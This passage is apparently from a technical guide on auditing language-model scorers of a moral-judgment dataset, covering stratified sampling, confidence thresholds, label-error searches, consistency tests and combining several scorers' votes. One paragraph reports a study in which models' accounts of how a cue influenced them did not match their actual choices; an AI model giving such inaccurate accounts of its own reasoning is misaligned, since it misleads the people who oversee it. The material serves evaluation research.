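For a yes-or-no outcome such as "this score is wrong", the spread is √[p × (1 − p)], where *p* is the group's error rate. This spread is 0.433 for the cases near a threshold and 0.14 for the clear ones. Multiplying each spread by its group's size gives 1,299 and 1,481, so the cases near a threshold get 500 × 1,299 ÷ 2,780 = 234 of the 500 checks. The clear cases get more than half of the checks because there are so many of them, but each one is about a third as likely to be chosen as a case near a threshold.

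This uneven sampling means that the team can't just count errors. Suppose the raters find 59 errors near a threshold and 5 among the clear cases. The raw rate is 64 out of 500, or 12.8 percent, which is far too high. The team has to weight each group by its share of the collection:

error rate = (3,000 ÷ 13,576) × (59 ÷ 234) + (10,576 ÷ 13,576) × (5 ÷ 266) = 7.0 percent

Each checked case near a threshold represents about 13 cases, and each checked clear case represents about 40. A simple random sample would need about 780 checks to be as precise.

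The formula requires the error rates that the team is trying to measure, so the team has to start with guesses. Bad guesses make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. For example, a team that expected only 0.1 percent errors among the clear cases would check about 100 of them and get a margin of 2.3 points instead of 1.8. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weighted estimate is unbiased for any grouping and any allocation, as long as the team samples at random within each group and checks at least one case in each.

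A sample that small also has a 13 percent chance of containing no errors. If it contains none, the team should use the upper limit on the error rate, about 3 percent here, instead of treating the rate as zero.

### Using models to choose the sample

A team can also use a second model to predict where the errors are. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced this approach for machine-learning models in general. According to the paper, labelling the points a model is least certain about will probably overestimate its error, because those points are harder than average, so the method reweights the results. Early versions had to retrain the second model as labels came in. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) removed this step and made the method practical for language models on text-classification tasks.

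These methods give more weight to cases that were less likely to be chosen. Liu and colleagues found that they did no better than random sampling when models write free text. If the second model is confident about a case that the tested model gets wrong, that case is rarely chosen, but when it is, its very large weight can distort the estimate.

Liu and colleagues' own method instead has a small model answer each question ten times, then sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. People then label a random sample from each group. This saved 22.9 percent of the labels on average. The method also divides the checks cautiously, first adding 0.75 to every group's spread. Since the spread of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.5, no group is sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. The team in the example samples cases near a threshold at 3.1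 times the rate of clear ones, which is more efficient if its guesses are right but riskier if they're wrong. Liu and colleagues tested their method on exam-style questions with known answers, so the saving on moral cases could be quite different.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose a sample for measuring how well a scorer agrees with people. The method draws 20 random subsets and calculates how well the scorer agrees with other language models on each. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to the agreement on the whole collection. Across 75 combinations of scorer and rating task, the method reduced the average error by 18.7 percent compared with a random subset and needed 32.5 percent fewer labels for the same accuracy.

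The gains are less impressive for a team that will only do this once. Metric Match came closer than a random subset in 54 percent of individual trials. It was closer about 59 percent of the time with 5 labels and about half the time with 50. Unlike random sampling, it doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. It also assumes that a subset with typical agreement among models will have typical agreement between models and people. That assumption is weakest for errors that the models share.

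### Accepting confident scores

A team can set a confidence threshold instead of a number of cases to read. It accepts every score whose confidence is above the threshold and sends the rest to people, which is known as escalation. Choosing the threshold is hard. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that language-model scorers are right significantly less often than their confidence suggests.

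Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the level with human labels. Their scorers chose the better of two texts, and a choice was correct if it matched the human preference. The user first decides how much disagreement with people to allow (α) and what risk of breaking that limit to accept (δ). The procedure is then as follows:

1. Collect human labels for a random calibration set. Most of their experiments used 500.
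2. Start with a very high confidence threshold. Count the calibration cases above it, and count how often the scorer disagrees with people on them.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, which holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Lower the threshold step by step and repeat the calculation. Keep the last threshold before the upper limit exceeds α.
5. Accept new scores above that threshold and escalate the others.

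With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold then satisfies:

P(scorer agrees with people, given confidence above the threshold) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a team sets both α and δ to 10 percent and gets these results from 500 calibration cases:

| Confidence threshold | Cases above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% |
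| 0.85 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 10.4% |

The team would choose 0.90, because at 0.85 the true rate could plausibly be above 10 percent even though the observed rate is below it. On a set of summaries, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90 percent agreement and tested their procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. When they used the observed rate without a margin for chance, GPT-4 reached the target in only 47.5 percent of the splits. The full procedure, which includes the margin, reached it in 90.8 percent, consistent with its guarantee, and accepted 55.7 percent of the cases.

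The procedure also passed difficult cases from cheap models to more expensive ones before leaving any unscored. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85 percent agreement with people, it accepted 63.2 percent of cases and needed GPT-4 for fewer than a fifth of those. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78 percent of all cases.

The better a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the more cases a team can accept without checking. GPT-4's estimates were poor when it was simply asked how confident it was. Jung and colleagues did better by prompting the model five times, each time with a few examples of judgments by a different person, and averaging the probabilities. On one dataset, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from about 22 points to 10. The models are old now, but the procedure works with any model that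 can supply a useful measure of confidence.

### What the guarantee assumes

The limit applies to the accepted cases as a whole. If the team in the example accepts the scores for 40 percent of the Moral Decision Dataset, or about 5,430 cases, as many as 543 of those scores could be wrong without breaking the limit. People would still have to read the other 8,146 cases, which would take about 680 hours at five minutes each.

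The errors may also cluster in one group. Suppose a scorer reports 90 percent confidence on many cases and is right on 96 percent of those about workplaces but only 84 percent of those about families. If the two groups are the same size, its confidence matches its overall accuracy. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats such biases as errors in confidence within groups and adjusts the confidence for many groups at once. The adjustment can also help groups that nobody has named, if the numerical representation of the text captures the pattern of errors. When the team knows which groups matter, the paper recommends naming them, because this gives a stronger guarantee.

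The calibration cases must also be a random sample of the kind of case the scorer will judge. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this rule by calibrating on texts from some AI models and testing on texts from others. The procedure still reached its target more than 90 percent of the time. This result is only mildly reassuring for moral cases, because a move from workplace disputes to family quarrels could be a larger change.

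The search for a threshold also assumes that agreement rises with confidence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that this relationship weakens when a scorer has many answers to choose from. They compared pairs of thresholds and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement. When Qwen2.5-72B chose the best of 5 summaries, this happened in 14 percent of pairs, and with 20 summaries it happened in 34 percent. Ordering the cases at random would give about 50 percent. Their remedy is to have the scorer make a shortlist and then choose from it. A choice between "right", "wrong" and "grey" should cause little trouble, but a scorer that picks the most important of ten moral principles might need the shortlist.

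Later methods also limit the error rate among accepted scores. *SCOPE* (2026) does this for comparisons between two responses. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets an uncertain scorer search the web, then flags the case for a person if it is still uncertain. A search could settle whether a landlord broke the law, but probably not whether a brother should pay for graduate school. The paper's experiments left out the flagged cases instead of having people review them.

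In a moral collection, reviewing the cases escalated to people may be the hardest part. On the cases that Jung and colleagues' scorers declined to judge, 81.5 percent of raters chose the majority answer, compared with 90.2 percent on the accepted cases. Escalation therefore tends to send people the cases where one person's answer is least reliable as a reference. A team should plan for several raters on each escalated case, or let raters give more than one reasonable answer.

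### Searching for suspect labels

Another way to find errors is to look for labels that don't fit the rest of the data. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced a widely used version. A model trained on the existing labels predicts the label of each case it didn't see in training. The threshold for each label is the average probability that the model gives that label on the cases that carry it.

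Suppose the model gives "wrong" an average probability of 0.7 on cases labelled "wrong". That average is the threshold for "wrong", so if the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.8 on a case labelled "not wrong", the method flags that case as suspect. Each label has its own threshold so that the method doesn't flag too many cases just because the model is generally more confident about one label.

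The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label. In a set of photographs, it can account for leopards being mislabelled as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but it assumes that every photograph of a leopard is equally likely to be mislabelled. Moral scores probably break this assumption, because a scorer is more likely to miss a subtle violation in a long post than an obvious one in a short post.

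In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used the method on ten well-known image, text and audio datasets. They had five people review each flagged label they checked, and on average 51 percent of these labels were wrong. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of all the labels were wrong. This is a minimum because nobody checked the labels that the method had not flagged.

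Such a search can miss most of the errors. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested confident learning with eleven models on 40,000 scanned pages. A full review of those pages had found that 11.8 percent had a wrong or doubtful label. Between 40 and 57 percent of the pages the method flagged had a bad label, so a reviewer checking them would find errors three to five times as often as by picking pages at random. But the method found only 10.5 to 22.8 percent of the bad labels and estimated the error rate at 2 to 6 percent.

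The most accurate of the eleven models found the fewest bad labels, probably because it had learned the dataset's patterns, including its mistakes. More than 3,000 pages labelled as letters were really memos, and a model trained on enough of them will learn to label such memos as letters. The 2021 study similarly found that larger models reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did. The same could easily happen with moral scores. If a scorer rates every lie as morally wrong, a model trained on its scores will learn to do the same, and none of those scores will look suspicious.

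### Noise audits of moral datasets

Moral datasets have had audits of their own. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, examined three collections of tweets, news articles and Reddit comments in which people had labelled the moral concerns, such as care, loyalty or authority. They used two measures to decide what to remove. The first is entropy, which is high when raters disagree about a text:

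entropy = −Σ share of raters × log(share of raters)

The entropy of the labels is zero when everyone chooses the same label. For the case of the brother's tuition, with its 6–4 split, entropy is 97 percent of the maximum for two labels, so this case would be among the first that people check.

The second measure is the silhouette coefficient, which applies to one rater's label on one text. A language model turns the texts into points, with similar texts close together. If *a* is the average distance to texts with the same label, and *b* is the average distance to texts with the nearest other label, then:

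silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A negative value means that the text resembles texts with a different label more than those with its own.

The researchers removed either the labels with the lowest silhouettes or the texts with the highest entropy, then trained a model on the rest to predict the majority's label. Removing the low-silhouette labels improved the predictions on all three datasets, while removing the same amount of data at random didn't. Removing the high-entropy texts helped on the tweets, slightly on the Reddit comments and not on the news articles. In the news collection, each rater looked for only one assigned moral concern in an article, so different labels didn't necessarily mean disagreement. Many passages also had just one label, which gives an entropy of zero even if that label is a mistake.

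These improvements are hard to interpret because the researchers removed the noisy data before splitting the rest into training and test sets, so the test set lost its hardest texts too. The model may have learned better, or the test may just have been easier, and the comparison with random removal can't show which.

A correct judgment can also look like noise if it is unusual. For example, a rater might correctly label a woman's lie to her violent ex-husband about where she lives "not wrong". Most posts about lying are labeled "wrong", so the post's average distance might be 0.8 to other "not wrong" posts and 0.4 to "wrong" posts, which gives a silhouette of (0.4 − 0.8) ÷ 0.8 = −0.5. The mistaken label "wrong" would get +0.5. An audit that removed labels with low silhouettes would remove the correct label and keep the mistaken one.

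Mokhberian and colleagues recognise that filtering could also remove the views of particular groups. They suggest balancing the removals across demographic groups or giving priority to labels from minorities. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, made nearly the opposite choice with data from similar sources. They counted a moral concern as present in a tweet or Reddit comment if even one rater marked it. This keeps minority views but lets one careless rater decide a label.

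A mismatch with the other labels is therefore a reason to read a case, but not to delete or change its label. It also isn't a reliable sign that the case is difficult. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) applied confident learning to a set of small photographs and found that people had shown no uncertainty about more than 30 percent of the images the method flagged.

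### Why some checks should always be random

Thresholds, confidence and label searches all depend on a visible sign that something may be wrong, and a confident error gives none. For example, in the Moral Decision Dataset, a language model that confuses the liar with the person who heard the lie could produce a score far from any threshold, so a team that reads only doubtful cases would miss the error.

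Asking another model often doesn't help find a scorer's confident errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied cheap scorers that return probabilities without explanations. They compared 84 of the most confident errors made by one scorer, Jev, with three language models' judgments of the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, when about 50 percent would be expected if their errors were independent. For a second scorer, the figures were 86.5 and 48 percent.

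Many of Jev's errors were on items where the human raters had disagreed, so some of its answers may have been defensible. Sending its uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single scorer, even with the most favourable threshold. This approach usually saved money because the cheap scorer handled many of the cases, but a team shouldn't expect it to catch many confident mistakes.

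The best protection is to check some cases at random, including some that look clear. Suppose 150 of the roughly 210 errors among the clear cases in the invented example are scores that are too lenient on landlords who keep a deposit without a reason. If those scores are all far from any threshold, a team that checks only cases near a threshold will find none of these errors. A random sample of 100 clear cases has a 76 percent chance of including at least one, and three such samples together have a 99 percent chance.

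In the example, moving 100 of the 500 checks from cases near a threshold to clear cases gives the team an estimate for the whole collection. The checks then find 102 errors instead of 125, because about 98 of every 100 clear cases are correct. But checking clear cases may still lead to more corrections. Once a rater notices the mistake about deposits, the team can search the collection for similar posts and could correct most of the 150 errors.

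Any single random sample will probably miss very rare errors, so it helps to draw a new one in every round of checking. New samples can also catch confident errors introduced by a new version of the scorer or a new source of posts, which earlier rounds could not have found.

A fifth of the checks is a reasonable share in this example, though the right share depends on how many cases look clear and how serious a hidden error would be. The team should mix the random cases with the flagged ones and not tell raters which is which. Otherwise the raters may look for faults in the flagged cases and hurry through the rest, which would make the scores on the clear cases look more accurate than they are.

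## Tests that need no human labels

Even a well-chosen sample leaves most cases in a collection unread, but a team can still test their scores by comparing them with one another. Suppose a scorer labels it "wrong" to refuse to pay for a brother's tuition. The team changes the brother's university from Leeds to Bristol and scores the case again. If the verdict is now "not wrong", the team knows, without asking anyone about the case, that one of the verdicts is mistaken.

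Scores can be tested without human labels by changing a case and checking how its score responds, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. Some changes shouldn't affect the score, such as a new town, a different order of answer options or a second run of the same prompt. Other changes should move it in a known direction. For example, if the person who refused turns out to be rich, the refusal shouldn't score better.

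When an irrelevant change to a case flips the verdict, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, so the error rate across both versions is at least half the flip rate. If 20 percent of cases flip, at least 10 percent of the verdicts are wrong. The flip rate sets no upper limit on the error rate, because a scorer that never flips could be wrong every time.

This reasoning assumes that only one verdict can be correct. If raters would accept either answer, a flip shows that the scorer's choice is arbitrary, but not that it made an error. The change also has to be irrelevant, which people need to confirm, though they can check only a sample of the changes.

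### Repeated runs

The simplest test is to score the same case several times with the same prompt and compare the results. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the scores can differ. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had models score machine-written text repeatedly and found that the scores from different runs agreed poorly and, in the worst case, were almost arbitrary.

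Running each case several times can help a team decide which cases to send to people. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports a test in which four models judged each Reddit dilemma three times. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1 percent of cases, and DeepSeek V3, the least steady of the four, did so in 86.6 percent. Cases whose verdicts varied between runs were more likely to flip when the researchers changed the text.

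A team can remove much of this noise by lowering the model's randomness setting or by taking the most common verdict from several runs. Neither step corrects an error that the scorer makes every time.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes a working system that uses repeated runs. MagicSchool, which makes AI products for teachers and students, uses machine scorers to monitor the products' output. At first, only 0.6 percent of the scorers' flags were correct. The team then required every repeated run to find a failure before the system raised a flag. It also chose the model for each scorer separately and softened the criteria. The share of correct flags rose to 49 percent, though it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the repeated runs.

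Requiring unanimity can also hide violations. The scorer in the invented 500-case check catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly marks 10 percent of other cases. If its errors were independent from run to run, requiring all three runs to mark a case would cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent, but it would catch only 51 percent of violations. If every run repeated the same errors, both rates would stay the same as for a single run.

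To check for misses, Russell's team invented outputs with egregious failures, and all 21 scorers caught every one. Scorers of moral cases can be tested the same way, because a case written to be obviously wrong doesn't need a human rating. But a scorer that catches obvious violations may still miss subtle ones.

### Labels, wording and examples

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) retested an earlier study in which language models played the Moral Machine game. The models chose between two outcomes of a crash, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and seemed to share some human preferences, such as saving people over pets. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the models often reversed their decisions. Swapping the labels between the two outcomes also changed the results.

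The earlier study had also spread the characters' features unevenly across the two labels. If Case 1 spares the younger group in 60 percent of the scenarios, a program that always answers "Case 1" will appear to prefer saving the young. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several features. These models, which date from 2024 or earlier, answered accurately under every wording when the scenario contained no dilemma, so the labels probably matter most where the choice is hard.

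A scorer may also lean towards "yes" or "no". The questions "Was it wrong to refuse?" and "Was it all right to refuse?" need opposite answers. Suppose a team asks both about 1,000 cases, and the scorer answers "no" to both in 150 cases and "yes" to both in 30. At least 180 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, and the imbalance suggests a lean towards "no". The team would probably have counted too few violations if it had asked only the first question, and too many if it had asked only the second.

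A similar test compares acts with omissions. In one version of a case, a seller lies about a car's brakes, and in the other, the seller says nothing about them. Many consequentialists would give both versions the same score if the outcomes are the same, while many deontologists think lying is worse than staying silent. A difference between the scores is an error only under a standard that treats acts and omissions alike, so the team has to state its standard before it runs the test.

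The examples in a scorer's prompt can shift its scores too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested a small Llama model that judged whether answers to questions about videos were correct. The prompt contained four worked examples, and the researchers varied how many ended in "yes". On one set of 200 answers, people accepted 56.5 percent. The model accepted 55 to 58 percent when one or two examples ended in "yes", but 86 percent when three did. With three, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. That set of examples also covered a different mix of question types, but a simpler test with one example gave a result in the same direction.

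The gap between 58 and 86 percent was visible without human labels, but it took human labels to show that 86 percent was the figure to distrust.

Möller and Ostermann (2026) report that the same model gives systematically different scores when it rates on a scale from 1 to 5 than when it answers true or false. A team could run a similar check on the Moral Decision Dataset by comparing the model's own labels with the formula's verdicts in every case. Some conflicts would come from the formula's weights rather than from mistakes, but any case that one method calls "morally wrong" and the other "morally right" is worth checking by hand.

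The position of the instructions can matter more than their wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, the part of a prompt that sets up the model's task. This flipped 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although GPT-4.1 had been the steadier of the two in repeated runs. Across the four models, 22.8 percent of verdicts flipped when the prompt asked for the explanation first. Models built to reason at length were not much steadier.

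These rates come from 100 unedited dilemmas, chosen so that four verdicts were equally common. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blame the other party, and those verdicts flip least often. The rates for ordinary posts would therefore be lower, but a team that changes its prompt halfway through a collection could still create a difference between the two halves that has nothing to do with the cases.

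### Irrelevant detail and point of view

The same study tested small edits to the text, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited dilemmas and found that all kept the core conflict. The small edits flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts. The paper treats this as noise, because 4 to 13 percent of cases, depending on the model, received different verdicts across the three identical runs.

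That comparison makes the models look less sensitive to edits than they are, because each unedited case had three runs in which a verdict could differ, while each edited text had only one. On a single extra run of the unedited text, GPT-4.1 would probably depart from its usual verdict in roughly 1 to 3 percent of cases, compared with 7.3 percent after a small edit. Trivial edits therefore seem to have a small effect on its verdicts.

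Retelling the story from another point of view changed many more verdicts. The researchers rewrote each post in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's language, and 24.3 percent of verdicts flipped. If each case has one correct answer, then by the earlier reasoning at least 12 percent of the verdicts across the two versions were wrong. The researchers also adapted the instructions to each format, which may explain part of the effect. Verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody were the most likely to flip, and in those cases readers might accept more than one answer.

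Two studies of irrelevant additions reach different conclusions. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional stories, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral cases and measured how the probability of each answer changed. In ambiguous dilemmas, it shifted by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On everyday situations, unpleasant stories made Google's small Gemma model 48 points more likely to answer "It's wrong". On posts from r/AITA, the shifts reached 28 points but had no consistent direction.

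Comparing an emotional story with a neutral one shows whether the emotion or just the extra text changed a model's answers. In clear-cut dilemmas, a small Llama model was about 30 points less likely to choose the moral option after an unpleasant story than with no story. Compared with neutral stories, the drop was at most 9 points, so most of the effect came from adding any text. Gemma's 48-point change does seem to come from the emotion, since neutral stories didn't make it harsher.

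Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, are more optimistic. They built MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 machine-written moral cases, and added emotional stories from the same collection, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories to the cases. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the additions. The researchers turned the features into lists of numbers and calculated their cosine similarity, which is higher when two texts have similar meanings.

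For the eight models, the average similarity between the clean and noisy versions was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for pairs of unrelated cases, so the models were clearly still responding to the same case. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, which Kilov and colleagues interpret as a change in format, not content. They also tested a much weaker model, whose similarity fell to the level of unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect failures.

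The average match score could still miss a failure that matters. Suppose a model lists ten features of the case in which a woman lies to her ex-husband about where she lives. After the addition, nine features still match at 0.90, but "he is violent" has disappeared, and the closest remaining feature matches it at only 0.60. The average falls from 0.90 to 0.87, which looks excellent even though the missing feature may decide the case.

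Shaw and colleagues measured verdicts, mostly from small models, while Kilov and colleagues measured which features larger and newer models identified. A scorer could identify the same features each time and still weigh them differently, so a team that relies on verdicts should test verdicts.

### Changes that should move a score

A scorer can pass all these tests even if its scores don't depend on the case. A team can detect this by changing details that ought to matter. If they change a bruise into a broken leg, for example, the act that caused it should score worse, or at least no better.

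In the Moral Decision Dataset, this would test only the language model. The threshold never moves as far as the term that changed, so the formula can't turn a worse consequence into a better verdict. A better verdict would have to come from the features and numbers the model supplied.

Other changes are harder to interpret. In one Reddit post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* originally blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the dilemmas, such statements raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. A scorer that flattered its users would have blamed narrators less often. But one can argue that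 self-assurance is relevant to how someone treated another person, so the shift in verdicts doesn't prove an error.

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* tests models with a short cue that favours one option, such as the user's preference, and then with a cue that favours the opposite option. The cues moved choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. In the trolley-style cases and a test of social bias, the two directions had unequal effects in about 40 percent of the conditions where models had looked neutral, which a single neutral score would have hidden. Some cues pushed models away from the option the cue favoured, and in 78 percent of the significant cases of this type, the models' accounts of the cue's influence didn't match their choices.

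### One rule or fifty-seven

Another test checks whether a scorer that applies written rules is logically consistent. Complying with a list of rules means complying with every rule in it. If the scorer finds that an act violates one rule, it should not clear the same act when more rules are added, unless another rule creates an exception.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that scorers often break this logic. In one example, a parent asks a chatbot whether melatonin, a sleep aid, is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replies that it is generally safe and that it would probably try it for a few weeks, without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 then judged this reply against rules that OpenAI has published for its models:

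| What the scorer checked | Violation? |
|---|---|
| "No topic is off limits", alone | no |
| "Be concise and conversational", alone | no |
| "Provide information without giving regulated advice", alone | yes |
| All 57 rules together, including these three | no |

The bottom two answers can't both be right unless one of the other rules excuses the reply. The scorer's explanation gives no such exception. It cites no major violations "on balance" and a possibly missing safety disclaimer. The scorer seems to have assessed whether the reply was bad overall, instead of the harder question of whether it broke any rule.

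In nearly all the inconsistencies, a scorer passed something under a long list of rules that it had marked as a violation under a single rule. These inconsistencies became more common as the list grew, for every model tested. Asking the models to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. In a moral collection, the same tendency could make a scorer miss a broken promise when it checks ten principles at once. A team can test for this by asking about each principle separately on a few hundred cases.

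Asking about each rule separately isn't automatically more accurate. If a scorer wrongly finds a violation 2 percent of the time for each rule, and these errors are independent, checking 57 rules separately will wrongly flag 68 percent of acts that break no rule. The inconsistency shows that one of the two methods is wrong, and people have to decide which.

The rules may also be at fault. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in which five models applied 56 rules to real conversations. The rules were adapted from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. The researchers treat such disagreement as a sign that a rule is ambiguous.

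### Estimating error rates from disagreements

A team with several scorers can go further and use their disagreements to estimate how often each one is wrong. The best-known method is the one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It works in four steps:

1. Guess the correct label for each case, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each scorer misses violations and raises false alarms.
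3. Recalculate the probability of each label for each case, giving more weight to the scorers that did better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A small example shows how agreement alone can reveal accuracy. Suppose scorers A and B agree on 74 percent of cases, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent. To keep the algebra short, assume that half of the cases are violations and that each scorer is equally accurate on violations and non-violations. If *a* and *b* are the accuracies of A and B, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

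agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b), so 2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

The three agreement rates give 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the two figures that involve A and dividing by the third leaves only A's accuracy:

(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, so 2a − 1 = 0.8 and a = 0.90

The same calculation gives 80 percent for B and 70 percent for C. The Dawid-Skene method weights the scorers' votes by these accuracies. If A answers "wrong" while B and C answer "not wrong", a majority vote labels the act "not wrong", but Dawid-Skene gives it a 49 percent chance of being a violation because A's vote has almost as much weight as the other two combined.

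To take the square root, the team has to assume that its scorers are mostly better than chance. Scorers that were right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as these three do, so the method can't distinguish the two cases.

Independence is a much less plausible assumption. Suppose A is right on 90 percent of cases, while B and C are each right on 70 percent but share most of their errors, perhaps because they learned from similar data. They agree with each other on 90 percent of cases, and A agrees with each of them on 66 percent. The method then reaches these estimates:

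| Scorer | True accuracy | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 68% |
| B | 70% | 95% |
| C | 70% | 95% |

The estimates now rank A, the best scorer, as the worst. The combined labels follow B and C wherever those two agree and are right on only 74 percent of cases, so the team would have done better with A alone. The team can't detect this from the three scorers' answers, because the wrong estimates fit every agreement rate perfectly. A hundred cases with human labels would usually be enough to reveal such a large mistake.

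### Panels and shared errors

Real scorers share enough errors to make this example realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families answer three sets of 1,000 questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli also calculated how accurate a majority vote of the nine models would be if their errors were independent, allowing for some questions being harder than others.

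| Question set | Best single model | Majority vote of nine | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | about 94% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | about 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | about 96% |

The vote did no better than the best model in any meaningful way, and on two of the sets it did worse. To express the overlap between errors, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

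effective votes = number of scorers ÷ [1 + (number of scorers − 1) × average correlation between their errors]

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the panel of nine was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the questions, and 9 percent of those answers were wrong, whereas almost none would have been if the models' errors were independent.

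Better ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The Dawid-Skene method and a vote weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11 percent of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

Panels can still be useful. The nine models averaged about 67.5 percent on MNLI, and the vote scored more than four points higher. A team without human labels doesn't know which model is best, and voting protects it from picking a poor one. Some of the shared "errors" may also be defensible answers, since Kohli deliberately included many questions that divided people.

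None of these questions asked for a moral verdict. On the Reddit dilemmas, the four models in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* agreed with one another on 71 percent of verdicts on average, so a panel would at least produce many disagreements to examine. But models tend to choose reasons given by other models more often than reasons given by people, which suggests some of their agreement comes from shared leanings.

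Letting scorers read each other's answers is unlikely to solve the problem. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports on a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, in which eight models reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a separate test, nine models decided whether to accept each paper. All nine agreed with one another against the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of papers when given the machine reviews, and on 5.8 percent when given the human reviews. Conference decisions aren't always right, but the result suggests that unanimous answers are weaker evidence when scorers have discussed a case than when they have worked separately.

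### A scorer's character

Developers now train models to have a certain character, which can affect how the models judge. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories, and the scores depended on the judge's character. The judges favoured stories by models of their own character or family only slightly, so in this experiment favouritism was a smaller problem than the overall differences in scoring between characters.

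A prompt can also tell the model to answer as a character, such as a strict priest. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* describes a test in which models filled in a standard questionnaire about moral concerns while playing various roles. The steadiness of a model's answers within a role depended mostly on its family. Claude models were the steadiest, and larger models were not systematically steadier than smaller ones.

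A team can rerun some cases with a different role in the prompt, or with no role, to see how much the scores depend on the role. But it can't easily remove a character that comes from training. A scorer with a severe character could give the same severe verdict on every run, even when irrelevant details such as the town or the weather change. Comparing it with a milder scorer would show that they differ, but not which is closer to the standard the team wants to apply.

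### Consistent and wrong

A severe scorer, for example, passes most consistency tests and is still wrong. The next table shows how four invented scorers would do on three tests. In the last test, the team changes a case about a selfish lie so that the lie protects someone from violence, which should make the verdict milder.

| Scorer | Second run | New town | Lie now protects someone |
|---|---|---|---|
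| Answers at random | often fails | often fails | often fails |
| Always answers "wrong" | passes | passes | fails |
| Condemns every lie | passes | passes | fails |
| Excuses any lie that helps someone | passes | passes | passes |

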